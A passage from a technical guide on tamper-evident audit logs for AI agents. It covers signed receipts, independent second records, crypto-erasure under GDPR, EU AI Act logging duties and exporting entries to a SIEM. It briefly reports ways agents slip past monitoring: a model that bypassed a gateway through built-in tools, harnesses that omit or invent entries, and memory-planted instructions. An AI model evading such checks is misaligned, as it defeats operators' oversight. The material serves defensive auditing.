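The running example needs another second writer to record the delete itself. If the harness sends the command over an open database connection, no new process starts and no file changes on the harness's machine. The proxy would show that the model proposed the delete, but only the database server's log would show that the command arrived.

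### Checking the operator

The firm would normally run the second writer too. Anchoring the outside ledger would stop the firm from rewriting it later, but not from running a proxy that writes false records from the start. Because the firm doesn't control the model provider's stored copies, Dai and colleagues retrieved them for all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the proxy's byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same findings on all 84 runs.

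The researchers checked only one provider, and the copies help only while the provider keeps them. Retrieving them presumably requires access to the firm's account, so the customer's contract should grant that access. The copies also record only what passed between the harness and the model. They can show that the agent proposed a command naming `db-prod`, but not what the server received.

The service that carries out an action is better placed to record it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which every service signs receipts for the calls it receives:

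1. The agent presents a signed authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The agent can't substitute another key without breaking the signature.
2. The service handles the call and writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
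4. The owner later finds the receipts with a hash of the token, then checks and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes.

Sello doesn't suit the running example as it stands. Figuera assumes an owner who distrusts the company that runs the agent. In the example, the firm is both owner and operator, and it probably runs the database server as well. If so, it would sign its own receipts, and only the firm could read them. The customer would benefit if another company hosted the database and encrypted the receipts to a key the customer held.

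Figuera also warns that a log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. Services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

Several other projects issue signed receipts for agent actions, but most leave the signing key on the operator's side. In Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent signs the receipts, while Pipelock uses a separate program that the operator runs. Signet lets the server that provides a tool sign with its own key, although Figuera's comparison table marks it as lacking this property. A buyer therefore needs to know who holds the signing key before relying on a product's receipts.

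### Why a seal cannot prove that nothing is missing

The provider's copies and the service's receipts both come from someone other than the party under suspicion. Zhao proves that such a source is necessary, given some assumptions about who can falsify what.

Suppose the firm claims that a person approved every delete its agents ran on production hosts in December. Its ledger shows two such deletes, both approved. Consider two possible histories. In history $w_1$, those were the only deletes. In history $w_2$, an agent also ran a third delete without approval, and the harness didn't record it. If the customer reads only the firm's records, $R$, then:

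$$R(w_1) = R(w_2), \quad \text{but the claim is true in } w_1 \text{ and false in } w_2$$

The customer sees the same entries, signatures and anchored chain heads in both histories. As with a missing field, a check that never gives a wrong answer therefore can't confirm the claim. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the firm never hashed or signed the missing delete.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the harness records them, the records could be identical even if nobody approved anything. The claim that every production delete was approved is easier to refute, because it takes only one delete in the database server's log with no matching entry in a complete and independent record of approvals.

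Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The modified aider shows that software can do both. Zhao's main result still holds if actions can be invented, because this only adds more possible histories with the same records, which makes a claim even harder to confirm. Refutations become less certain if the only evidence of a violation is the audited party's own entry, though few firms would invent evidence against themselves.

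Zhao also assumes that independent records are accurate and beyond the audited party's control, and treats a server run by another team in the same company as an independent source. This makes sense when a company audits one of its own teams, but a customer who suspects the whole company would want a record from outside it.

The proof applies only if an agent could break the rule without leaving a trace in an independent record. A firm can change this by allowing its agents to reach production hosts only through a system that someone else runs and logs. The customer's confidence would then come from that system's log rather than from the seal on the firm's ledger. Zhao doesn't claim that an independent record is enough by itself, since an agent might find a way around it.

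Certainty is also a higher standard than most auditors use. Financial auditors examine samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao's model omits both practices. If the customer picks fifty production deletes at random from the database server's log and finds all fifty in the firm's ledger, the customer can be 95% confident that the ledger is missing less than about 6% of the deletes in the server's log. This may be enough for many contracts, but even a spot check requires a second record to compare with the ledger.

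That record also has to identify who acted. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log contains three emails, while the mail gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. An entry can also get lost on its way to the system that compares the logs. Giving every agent an account that no person uses would remove the possibility that a person sent the fourth email.

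### Where to capture events

A firm can record an agent's actions at several points between the model and the affected system. Each point gives a different view and leaves different ways for an action to escape:

| Capture point | What it records well | How it can miss an action |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Proposals, policy decisions and approvals | The harness omits or misstates it |
| Gateway | Tool calls that pass through it | The agent uses another tool or route |
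| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections | The action happens on another machine |
| Receiving service | The command that arrived and its result | The agent uses a different service |

A gateway is a separate program that tool calls must pass through. Aegis, the interceptor that Nian and colleagues measured, is a gateway that signs and chains its records. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds or less for 99% of calls, including the trip to Aegis and back. The researchers tested their own tool and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the result. Aegis has no built-in way to recover lost records. It also appears to depend on code in the agent's software to send it each call, so a call that skipped this code would leave no record.

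*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two agent programs with the gateway on a separate machine but the agents' built-in shell, file and web tools left on. The model bypassed the gateway and used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action. Kodathala recommends disabling those tools, blocking other network routes, and keeping passwords at the gateway so that the agent never has them. By default, this gateway only allows or denies calls, and the agent's software runs the allowed calls, so an "allow" for a delete in the gateway's log doesn't prove that the delete took place.

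One way to test a gateway is to interrupt it while agents are working. *Mandato* (2026) plans to restart its gateway and cut off the service that makes its decisions, then measure what percentage of the calls that reached the tools have a log entry. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. A buyer could ask any gateway vendor for the results of such a test.

Recording in the operating system is harder for an agent to avoid. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts a gateway in the kernel, and the agent can reach outside services only through it. Adding a hash-chained record took 0.73 microseconds per decision. However, the design doesn't save the chain to disk at every decision, because each save would take about a millisecond. For an agent that waits seconds for each reply, that extra delay seems worth accepting to avoid losing the latest entries in a crash.

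Ordinary operating-system logs are less informative because, as Zhang points out, they don't connect system calls to a particular agent action. They work better as a check on the harness's ledger than as a replacement for it.

Attested hardware might let outsiders trust a recorder on the operator's own machine. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't alter, and can sign a statement of which program is running there. Zhang proposes this as future work for PunkGo, which currently can't withstand someone with full control of the machine. The customer could then verify that the firm was running the published recorder unmodified. But PunkGo would still record whatever the agent's software submitted, including false accounts, which would then look more trustworthy. Running the whole harness in the protected area would help more, because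 the customer could check in the published code whether it logs every call. Even then, the firm could run a second, unprotected agent with the same database password.

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every type of consequential action and routinely comparing the records. In the running example, the provider's copies could confirm what the agent read, proposed and reported, and the database server's log could confirm the delete and its result. Neither covers the policy check at entry 5, which the firm may have the most reason to falsify. To verify that entry, the customer would need the policy check to run at a gateway operated by someone other than the firm.

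## Confidentiality, retention and legal duties

A second writer makes the ledger easier to check, but it also adds another copy of whatever the agent read. If the ticket at entry 2 quotes a shopper's phone number, and the configuration file at entry 3 contains the password for `db-prod` as well as the host name, then the phone number and the password end up in the harness's ledger, the proxy's log and the model provider's copies. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to decide whether a claim is true, with limits on access and retention. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered input from 23 experts on how to report security incidents that involve agents. The experts' concerns included data leaks and attacks on the reporting systems.

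Passwords are easier to keep out of the log because no investigator needs them. If a gateway such as Kodathala's aiAuthZ holds the passwords, the agent refers to each one by a name, and the gateway fills in the real value only after allowing the call. A log of what the agent sent then contains only the names.

The phone number is harder to handle. If the harness leaves the ticket out of the ledger, the firm loses the evidence of what the agent was asked to do. But if the ledger holds the ticket's text and the shopper later asks the firm to delete the number, the firm has to change entry 2, which breaks the link into entry 3 just as tampering would.

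### Chaining the record and encrypting the content

The usual answer is to keep the content out of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide each entry into a payload, which holds the content, and a short record, which holds a hash of the payload and a few details such as the time and the tool's name:

```
record 2    time: 14:01:52   tool: read_ticket
            payload hash: 8e15...   previous: 90ab...
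payload 2   (encrypted, stored separately)
```

In general, such a scheme works as follows:

1. The harness hashes the content of entry 2 and puts the hash in the record.
2. Only records go into the hash chain and the Merkle tree, so the anchors depend on the payloads only through their hashes.
3. The harness encrypts the payload and stores it away from the chain, with the key in a third place.
4. To show an auditor entry 2, the firm hands over the encrypted payload and its key. The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the record.
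5. To erase the content, the firm destroys the key.

The records are unchanged after step 5, so the chain still verifies and still leads to the chain head that the customer holds. Nobody can read the payload, even from encrypted copies in backups the firm has forgotten about. Sharif's record format also separates the record from the payload, storing only a hash of a tool's arguments.

Destroying the key does not erase unencrypted copies, such as the ticket text the firm may have exported to its SIEM. The number may also appear in several payloads, because the harness resends the earlier conversation to the model in each round. If the ledger keeps the full text of every model call, the firm has to find every payload that contains the number before it can erase the number.

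### Redaction in aiAuthZ

Kodathala's gateway shows why a chain can survive erasure. Each decision is one row in a database, and the row's hash covers the previous hash, the row's number and its main fields:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the canonical encoding of those fields, which include hashes of the content and the gateway's decision but not the encrypted content itself. When a row passes the retention limit, the software empties the columns that hold encrypted content and marks the row as redacted, but never deletes it. A verifier that recomputes $h_i$ still gets the same value because $f_i$ has not changed. The redaction also adds a new row to the chain, so a reader can see that it took place. Kodathala reports that the software passed all 58 of its tests, which cover erasure, edits and deletions.

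Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying a key, but the software deletes the encrypted text instead. A single master key protects all the rows, so the firm couldn't destroy it to erase just one. If last month's backup contains the deleted row, the master key can still decrypt it.

Redaction can also leave some personal data in the remaining fields. aiAuthZ records a reason for each decision, and when it refuses access to a file, the reason includes the file's path. If that path contains a patient's name, the name would probably stay in the chain after the redaction.

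Redaction also gives a dishonest operator a way to destroy evidence. The firm could redact entry 6 on 13 November, and the chain would still verify. The customer's main protection is the row that records the redaction, since a redaction one day after an incident looks suspicious if the firm's policy is to keep content for a year. The contract should also require the firm to stop redacting as soon as the customer reports a problem, and to record a reason for every redaction outside the normal schedule.

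### Disclosing a few entries

The customer needs to read entries 4 to 7, but the same ledger may hold entries about other customers. If one key encrypts everything, the firm can't hand it over without revealing them all. The Flight Recorder therefore gives each entry its own key. It derives the keys in two steps with HKDF, a standard function that turns one secret into many keys. A master secret gives a key for each epoch $t$, and the epoch's key gives a key for each entry $i$ in it:

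$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

The firm gives the customer the four keys for entries 4 to 7. The customer can't derive $K_t$ from them, so they can't compute the key to any other entry. The firm doesn't have to store thousands of keys, because it can compute each one when it needs it.

The scheme's weakness is that anyone who obtains $K_t$, for example through a court order, can compute the key of every entry in the epoch. If an epoch has a hundred entries, a lawyer who obtained $K_t$ to read entry 6 could also read the other 99. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their scheme limits disclosure only when the audit is cooperative. For compelled audits, they suggest future work on zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an entry complied with a policy without revealing its content.

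A simpler change would be to give every entry an independent random key. This would take about 32 bytes per entry and leave no epoch key to hand over. A court could still order the firm to produce all the keys, but it would have to ask for them, and the firm could object to each one it thought irrelevant.

Independent keys would also make erasure easier. In the Flight Recorder, deleting $k_{t,2}$ doesn't erase the payload because the firm can derive the key again from $K_t$. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the firm has to destroy or replace the epoch's key material. By the same logic, it also has to destroy the master secret, since anyone who has it can recompute $K_t$ from the epoch's number. To erase one phone number, the firm would first have to use a new master secret to re-encrypt every payload it wanted to keep. This wouldn't affect the chain, because the records contain hashes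 of the unencrypted payloads, but it is a lot of work for one request. With independent keys, the firm deletes one key for each payload that contains the number.

### When a hash reveals the content

Anyone can recover personal data from its hash by guessing if there are few plausible values, just as an auditor can sometimes recover a short command. There are fewer than 45,000 possible birth dates for people alive today, and one modern graphics card can try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in seconds.

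Hashing the whole ticket instead of the number alone protects the number only from people who lack the rest of the text, and many people may have it. Suppose the firm grants the shopper's request by blanking out the number in its ticket system and destroying the key to payload 2. An employee who can read the edited ticket and the old payload hash can then recover the number by trying each possible number in the gap until the hash matches, even though the firm had every reason to think both pieces of data were harmless.

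The remedy is to hash a random value together with the content $m$:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

If $r$ is 128 random bits, nobody can test a guess without knowing $r$. The harness stores $r$ inside the encrypted payload, so destroying the key makes both the payload and $r$ unreadable. An auditor who receives the payload also receives $r$ and can check the hash. A random value stored unencrypted beside the hash would not help, because a guesser could include it when hashing each guess.

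Kodathala's design and the Flight Recorder both hash the content directly. A firm that builds on either design should add the random value from the start, because it can't replace the old hashes once they are in the chain. Other hashes in an entry need the same precaution. In the running example, entry 6 also contains a hash of the ticket in its context field, and if that field is readable, the guesser can check guesses against that hash instead.

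### Whether destroying a key counts as erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when the organisation holding it no longer needs it. The regulation does not define erasure, so people can disagree about whether a ledger's content has been erased if it is unreadable but still on disk.

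The argument for key destruction is that it achieves the purpose of erasure, because no one can recover the data. But the record and its encrypted payload both remain, and the payload would become readable if a copy of the key turned up or someone broke the cipher. Bindschaedler and colleagues present key destruction as an operational mechanism. In their view, whether it satisfies the law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

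The last condition probably matters most here. Record 2 contains only a time, a tool name and two hashes, so it reveals almost nothing about the shopper if the payload hash includes a random value. But if entry 1 names the developer who made the request, destroying the payload's key still leaves a permanent record of who used the agent and when. The firm could instead record a random identifier and keep the matching names in a separate list, where it can delete them. It should also delete the encrypted payloads wherever it can reach them, and rely on key destruction for the copies it can't reach.

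The right to erasure has exceptions for data that another law requires an organisation to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim. The customer's complaint about the lost orders might justify keeping the ticket until the dispute ends, but the firm would have to explain why it also needed the shopper's number. The first exception covers the log only to the extent that a law requires the firm to keep it.

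### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains such a requirement, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A coding agent that maintains a software firm's databases probably fits neither category. An agent that ranked the firm's job applicants would probably be high-risk.

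Three articles deal with logs. Article 12 covers how the system is built. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

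Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

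By default, some agents keep their logs for much less than six months. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after thirty days, and OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after one day. A deployer that used either for a high-risk purpose would have to change the settings or copy the logs elsewhere.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for retention doesn't apply if other law provides otherwise, "in particular" EU data protection law. But the GDPR has its own exception for legal obligations, such as those in the AI Act, so a firm that receives an erasure request in the second month can't settle the matter by citing either law alone. Separating payloads from records at least narrows the question to the content, because the firm can keep the record of the event either way.

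Under Article 26, police who use biometric identification to search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation, which they may request up to 48 hours later. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They must also document each use in the police file. Separating encrypted payloads from the record can help here, because police could destroy the key to the face image and the match but keep the record that a search took place.

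None of the three articles requires cryptographic tamper evidence. Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other way to detect later changes, so a system that writes plain JSONL files could satisfy its wording. A firm that edited entry 6 within six months would arguably have failed to keep the log, but nobody outside the firm could detect the edit from the log itself. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, as Zhao points out, or who should write them.

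Pustozerova and colleagues add that the three articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory, or delegation between agents. They also doubt that keeping logs for six months is enough. An attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory gradually, and by the time anyone notices, the firm may have deleted the entries that show how the attack began. A firm that wants to investigate such attacks will have to record more than the Act requires and keep it for longer.

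### When the duties apply

Much published advice gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which these duties began. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, told companies to build their systems for that "unchanged" deadline, and an editor's note later added that the EU institutions had agreed to postpone it. The date was right under the original Act for Annex III uses, but it no longer is. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and moved the dates without changing the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26:

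| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Such earlier systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The third row could exempt many systems. A company that puts a recruitment agent into service in November 2027 has no logging duty under the Act until it significantly changes the agent's design. Providers often replace the models behind their agents, and whether a new model counts as a significant change will probably be disputed.

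By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products. This power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the Commission could relax a manufacturer's logging duties but not a deployer's. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write the substance of Articles 12 and 19 into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. It isn't required to carry over Article 26.

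The European Union did not postpone Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues give its starting date as 2 August 2026. However, the EU postponed other rules, including those that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whom Article 73 binds before December 2027. Once it applies, providers without usable logs will have little evidence on which to base their reports.

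### Two standards near completion

The postponement happened partly because the technical standards were late. Article 12 states a goal, and standards are supposed to explain how to meet it. Two of them deal with logging: the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, and the European standard prEN 18229-1, from the committee that writes standards to support the AI Act.

Both standards were close to completion in September 2026. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had been at stage 50.20 since 28 August, when national standards bodies begin an eight-week final vote. Voting would therefore end in late October. The European standard was listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao and the other researchers could not read either text, so they could not say whether either standard specifies the records that would settle a claim.

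The European standard could matter more to companies in the EU. If the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. An international standard doesn't have this effect unless Europe adopts it. Neither standard can add a duty to the Act, since providers may show compliance in other ways. But if the final European text recommends hash chains or signatures, many providers will probably adopt them, because following the standard is easier than defending an alternative. Until then, a customer who wants a tamper-evident ledger has to ask for one in the contract.

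## Exporting records to a SIEM

The software firm's security analysts search the logs of many systems at once in a SIEM and don't read the agent's ledger. Entry 6 therefore helps them only if a copy reaches the SIEM soon after the harness writes it. But a SIEM rewrites records to fit its own fields, and nobody can recompute the ledger's hash from the rewritten row.

### From the ledger to the search index

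A program called an exporter copies the entries. Entry 6 typically goes through six steps:

1. *Collect*: the exporter reads the entry from the ledger after the harness has hashed and signed it.
2. *Buffer*: it puts the entry in a queue on disk, in case the network or the SIEM is down.
3. *Map*: it rewrites the entry into the fields that the SIEM uses for all its sources, which is called normalization.
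4. *Send*: it sends the entry to the SIEM, usually in a batch with others.
5. *Acknowledge*: the SIEM confirms that it has the batch, and the exporter removes the batch from its queue.
6. *Index*: the SIEM adds the entry to its search index, where analysts and detection rules can find it.

In some systems the mapping happens after the entry arrives, which makes the hash easier to check.

Bernstein, the agent orchestrator with the MAC-chained log, can export to Splunk, Elasticsearch and several other destinations. Its sample configuration sets a batch size of 100 entries and sends whatever has accumulated every 30 seconds. The running example produces only eight entries, so they could wait the full 30 seconds, by which time the database is gone. Sending the proposal at entry 4 immediately would help a little, but a person would rarely have time to intervene, so the policy check has to stop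 the command.

If the exporter discards a batch as soon as it has sent it, the batch can be lost if the collector crashes. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, describe a stricter method designed for system logs that AI agents will read. The exporter numbers its records without gaps and keeps each batch on disk until the collector acknowledges it. Before acknowledging a batch, the collector checks the signature, the sequence numbers and the hash link to the previous batch, and rejects the batch if anything is missing. The exporter's buffer has a fixed size, so a long enough outage could still overflow it.

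Bernstein retries a failed batch at increasing intervals, then stops and adds it to a count of failures. The entries are still in the ledger, so the operator can send them again. The guide calls the SIEM "a mirror, not the master copy". Somebody has to watch the failure count, or entries will be missing from the SIEM without anyone knowing.

### Entry 6 in four formats

**Syslog** is an old format for log messages that almost every SIEM accepts. Its current version, RFC 5424, has a short header, a block of named values and free text, with nothing specific to AI agents. The March version of Sharif's Agent Audit Trail fills this gap with a mapping. Applied to the firm's own entry 6, it gives one long line, broken here to fit:

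```
<134>1 2026-11-12T14:03:20Z agent-host coding-agent - tool_call
[aat@32473 record_id="6" session_id="s-1112" trust_level="L1"
prev_hash="a81c..."] {"id":6,"time":"2026-11-12T14:03:20Z", ...}
```

This format loses the least information because the whole entry goes into the free text at the end. The number 134 combines a category with a severity of 6, which means "informational". Sharif sets the severity by the outcome alone: informational for a success, notice for a denied action and error for a failure. Successfully deleting a production database is therefore rated less severe than failing to read a text file. If the firm saves money by discarding informational messages, it will discard entry 6. The firm should also base the severity on the type of action.

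**Common Event Format (CEF)**, which came from the SIEM vendor ArcSight, has a fixed header followed by pairs of names and values:

```
CEF:0|ExampleFirm|coding-agent|1.0|tool_call|run_sql|9|externalId=6
rt=1794492200000 dhost=db-prod act=DROP DATABASE orders
outcome=success cs1Label=entryHash cs1=5d27...
```

An analyst can search for `dhost=db-prod` immediately, but CEF has no standard fields for policy checks, approvals or the documents an agent read. The firm has to put these into a few custom fields, such as `cs1`, which another firm will probably use for something else.

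**The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)** is a shared set of event types and fields for security data. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. A profile is an optional group of fields that can be attached to several event types. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, generated from a development version of the next release, shows that the AI profile applies to API, datastore and process activity. The profile describes the model and the message context, such as the protocol, roles and session. It has no fields for a policy verdict or a human approval.

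A separate mapping comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. In OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, a tool call becomes an "API Activity" event, with most of the details about the agent in a section called `unmapped`. Entry 6 in this style, shortened, looks like this:

```
{
  "class_uid": 6003, "class_name": "API Activity",
  "activity_id": 4, "activity_name": "Delete",
  "severity_id": 4, "status": "Success",
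  "time": 1794492200000,
  "actor": {"user": {"name": "coding-agent", "type": "AI Agent"}},
  "api": {"operation": "run_sql"},
  "dst_endpoint": {"hostname": "db-prod"},
  "metadata": {"version": "1.8.0", "sequence": 6,
               "original_event_uid": "6"},
  "raw_data": "{\"code_provenance\":{\"harness\": ...",
  "unmapped": {"command": "DROP DATABASE orders",
               "rule": "cleanup-commands", "rule_version": 14,
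               "approval_requested": false,
               "previous_hash": "a81c...", "entry_hash": "5d27..."}
}
```

This version differs from OWASP's examples in its activity number. The examples give every tool call the number 1, which means "Create" in this event type, even when the tool only reads from a database. A firm that copied them would record the deletion of `orders` as a creation, and a search for the "Delete" number would miss it.

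**OpenTelemetry** is an open-source project for the traces that developers use to find faults. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the details of model calls, agents and tools. A tool call becomes a span, meaning a record of one timed operation:

```
execute_tool run_sql
  gen_ai.operation.name       execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name            run_sql
  gen_ai.tool.call.id         call_71
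  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  {"host": "db-prod",
                               "command": "DROP DATABASE orders"}
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the last field optional and off by default because it may contain sensitive data. Without it, the span shows that the agent ran some SQL and how long it took. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name and version and a conversation identifier, but a firm would have to define its own fields for the policy verdict, the approval and the ledger's hashes.

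These conventions also change often. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including details of tool calls in 1.38 and conventions for MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, in 1.39. The project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. A firm that uses the conventions should record the version with each span. It should also turn off sampling for the agent's actions. Many installations keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, which is enough to measure average speed but may leave out the record of a particular deletion.

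### Why the hash no longer matches

The ledger's hash for entry 6 covers the entry's exact bytes. The OCSF row renames `host` to `dst_endpoint.hostname`, converts the time from text to a number, and omits some fields. A canonical encoding can undo changes in spacing and field order, but it can't reverse the renaming and conversion or restore the missing fields.

In Bernstein, for example, a record on disk stores the resource type, `task`, and identifier, `TASK-001`, in separate fields. The exporter joins them as `task/TASK-001`, adds fields for the action and outcome, and drops the previous entry's tag. It keeps the entry's own tag, so an analyst can compare it with the tag in the ledger to check whether somebody has rewritten the ledger since the export. But the tag no longer protects the exported row, because someone with write access to the SIEM could change the other fields without changing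 the tag, and the comparison would still pass.

Sending the original entry in a field of its own may not be enough either. According to Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF*, the parser for Google's SIEM has split the contents of `raw_data` into separate fields since November 2025, joining nested names with underscores. This can't always be reversed, because a field `b_c` inside `a` and a field `c` inside `a_b` both become `a_b_c`. A firm should therefore test whether it can recover the original bytes from its SIEM before relying on them.

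### Carrying the proof along

The remedy is to include in each row what a reader needs to repeat the check: the ledger's identifier, the sequence number, the previous hash, the entry's own hash and the original bytes. OCSF has standard fields for some of these. Tenzir, a company that makes security data pipelines, documents the fields for the sequence number, the source's own identifier and a list of the programs that handled the event in transit. Query's *Base Event* lists fields for the raw data, its hash and its size. Elastic, another SIEM vendor, has a similar hash field in its schema. Its *Event Fields* says the field is there "to be able to demonstrate log integrity".

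These standard hash fields cover only the raw entry, while the ledger's hash also covers the entry before it, so the ledger's hashes have their own fields under `unmapped` above. A reader with the original bytes can then repeat the ledger's check, which must still end at a head held by an outsider. Encoding those bytes as Base64, which represents any data as plain text, makes a parser less likely to break them up but adds about a third to their size.

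Verifying the entry before mapping it is simpler. A collector on another machine receives the original bytes, checks the signature and the hash link, then maps the entry and adds the result of the check to the row. The collector in He and Yu's system works in this order, and a second check runs whenever someone reads the records. The system detected all 500 alterations they made to stored data. They assume the sending software and the collector can be trusted, so the result doesn't cover a harness that signs false entries.

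An exporter that removes personal data before sending an entry also causes the hash check to fail. If the firm has already separated each entry into a chained record and an encrypted payload, it can avoid this by exporting the record unchanged, without the payload.

Checking individual entries won't reveal that the SIEM has stopped receiving them, so a scheduled job should also compare chain heads. The job queries the SIEM, for example every fifteen minutes, for each ledger's highest sequence number and the hash of that entry, then compares them with the ledger and the latest outside anchor. In the example, all three should have sequence number 8 and hash `16e4...`. If the SIEM has only reached 5, delivery is late or has stopped. If it has reached 8 with a different hash, somebody has changed one of the copies, and the anchor shows which one.

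### When delivery goes wrong

Most mismatches will have ordinary causes. If the monitoring team gets an alert for each one, it will soon ignore them all, so the job has to separate delivery faults from possible tampering.

Duplicates are the most common fault. If the SIEM's acknowledgement gets lost, the exporter sends the batch again, and the SIEM has two copies of entry 6. The SIEM can drop the second copy if the ledger identifier, sequence number and hash all match. If only the hash differs, the SIEM should keep both rows, because the mismatch may be evidence of a fork or a rewritten entry. An agent that restarts its numbering at 1 would cause false alarms, so He and Yu give each restart its own identifier.

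Entries can also arrive late or out of order. The sequence numbers restore the order, but a detection rule can still miss a late entry. Suppose the network fails at 14:02 and entry 6 doesn't reach the SIEM until 16:00. A rule that runs every five minutes and searches for events dated within the last five minutes will never find it. The rule should search by arrival time instead. The job that checks for gaps should also wait until the exporter's normal retry period has passed before it reports one.

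A sender that drops entries because of a full buffer or a crash should record the loss. In He and Yu's design, senders include a count of dropped records in their periodic summaries. Sharif requires an agent that resumes after a crash to insert an error record documenting the gap. Such a record makes the loss visible, but someone who deliberately deleted the entries could write one too.

Missing entries are harder to notice at the end of a run than in the middle. If entries 6 to 8 never arrive, the SIEM still has an unbroken sequence from 1 to 5. Sharif recommends that monitoring systems look for sessions without a closing record. The exporter can also send a short message every minute with the latest sequence number and chain head, even when the agent is idle. If these messages stop while the model provider is still receiving requests from the agent, someone should investigate.

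Syslog receivers may truncate long entries. RFC 5424 requires them to accept messages of up to 480 bytes and recommends that they accept up to 2,048. Sharif recommends keeping records under 64 kilobytes, which is 32 times the larger of those sizes, and rejects only records above 256 kilobytes. Receivers truncate messages from the end, so hashes in the block of named values, near the front, will usually survive. OCSF has one field that marks an event as truncated and another that gives its original size. An analyst shouldn't accept that mark as the explanation for missing content until someone has fetched the full entry from the ledger and checked it.

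Clock errors can also make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the harness records the policy check at 14:03:18 and the delete at 14:03:20, but the database server's clock is ten seconds slow. The server's record puts the delete at 14:03:10, so in the SIEM the database appears to have been deleted before the policy check. Agbabian (2024), in an introduction to OCSF, distinguishes the source's original time from a normalized time that corrects for clock errors and batching delays, and from the time when the SIEM logged the event. The exporter should put its correction in the normalized field and leave the original unchanged, because the ledger's hash covers the original. Agbabian's method of estimating clock error assumes that network delay is much smaller than the error, so it can't determine the order of events a few milliseconds apart.

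The alerts that remain after these allowances need a person to look at them:

| Finding | Innocent cause | Worrying cause |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence number is still missing after the retry period | Full buffer or failed batch | Someone deleted or withheld an entry |
| One number has two hashes | Restarted numbering | Fork or rewritten entry |
| The hash doesn't match the original bytes | Truncation or a changed parser | Someone edited the row |
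| No messages arrive from a working agent | Crashed exporter | Someone cut the connection |

Sharif requires flagging every broken chain as critical and alerting the operator within an hour if the system is high-risk. An hour seems slow for an agent that can delete a database in seconds, and the comparison job can easily run more often.

### When the SIEM's copy is a witness

Suppose an intruder takes over the harness's machine at 14:10 and changes `db-prod` to `db-test` in entry 6 of the ledger. The SIEM received that entry at 14:03:50, so its copy still contains `db-prod`. The intruder can steal the exporter's access token, but if the firm has set the token's permissions properly, the intruder can only use it to add rows to the SIEM. Bernstein's guide recommends comparing the ledger with the SIEM's copy after a chain breaks, because the comparison can show which fields changed.

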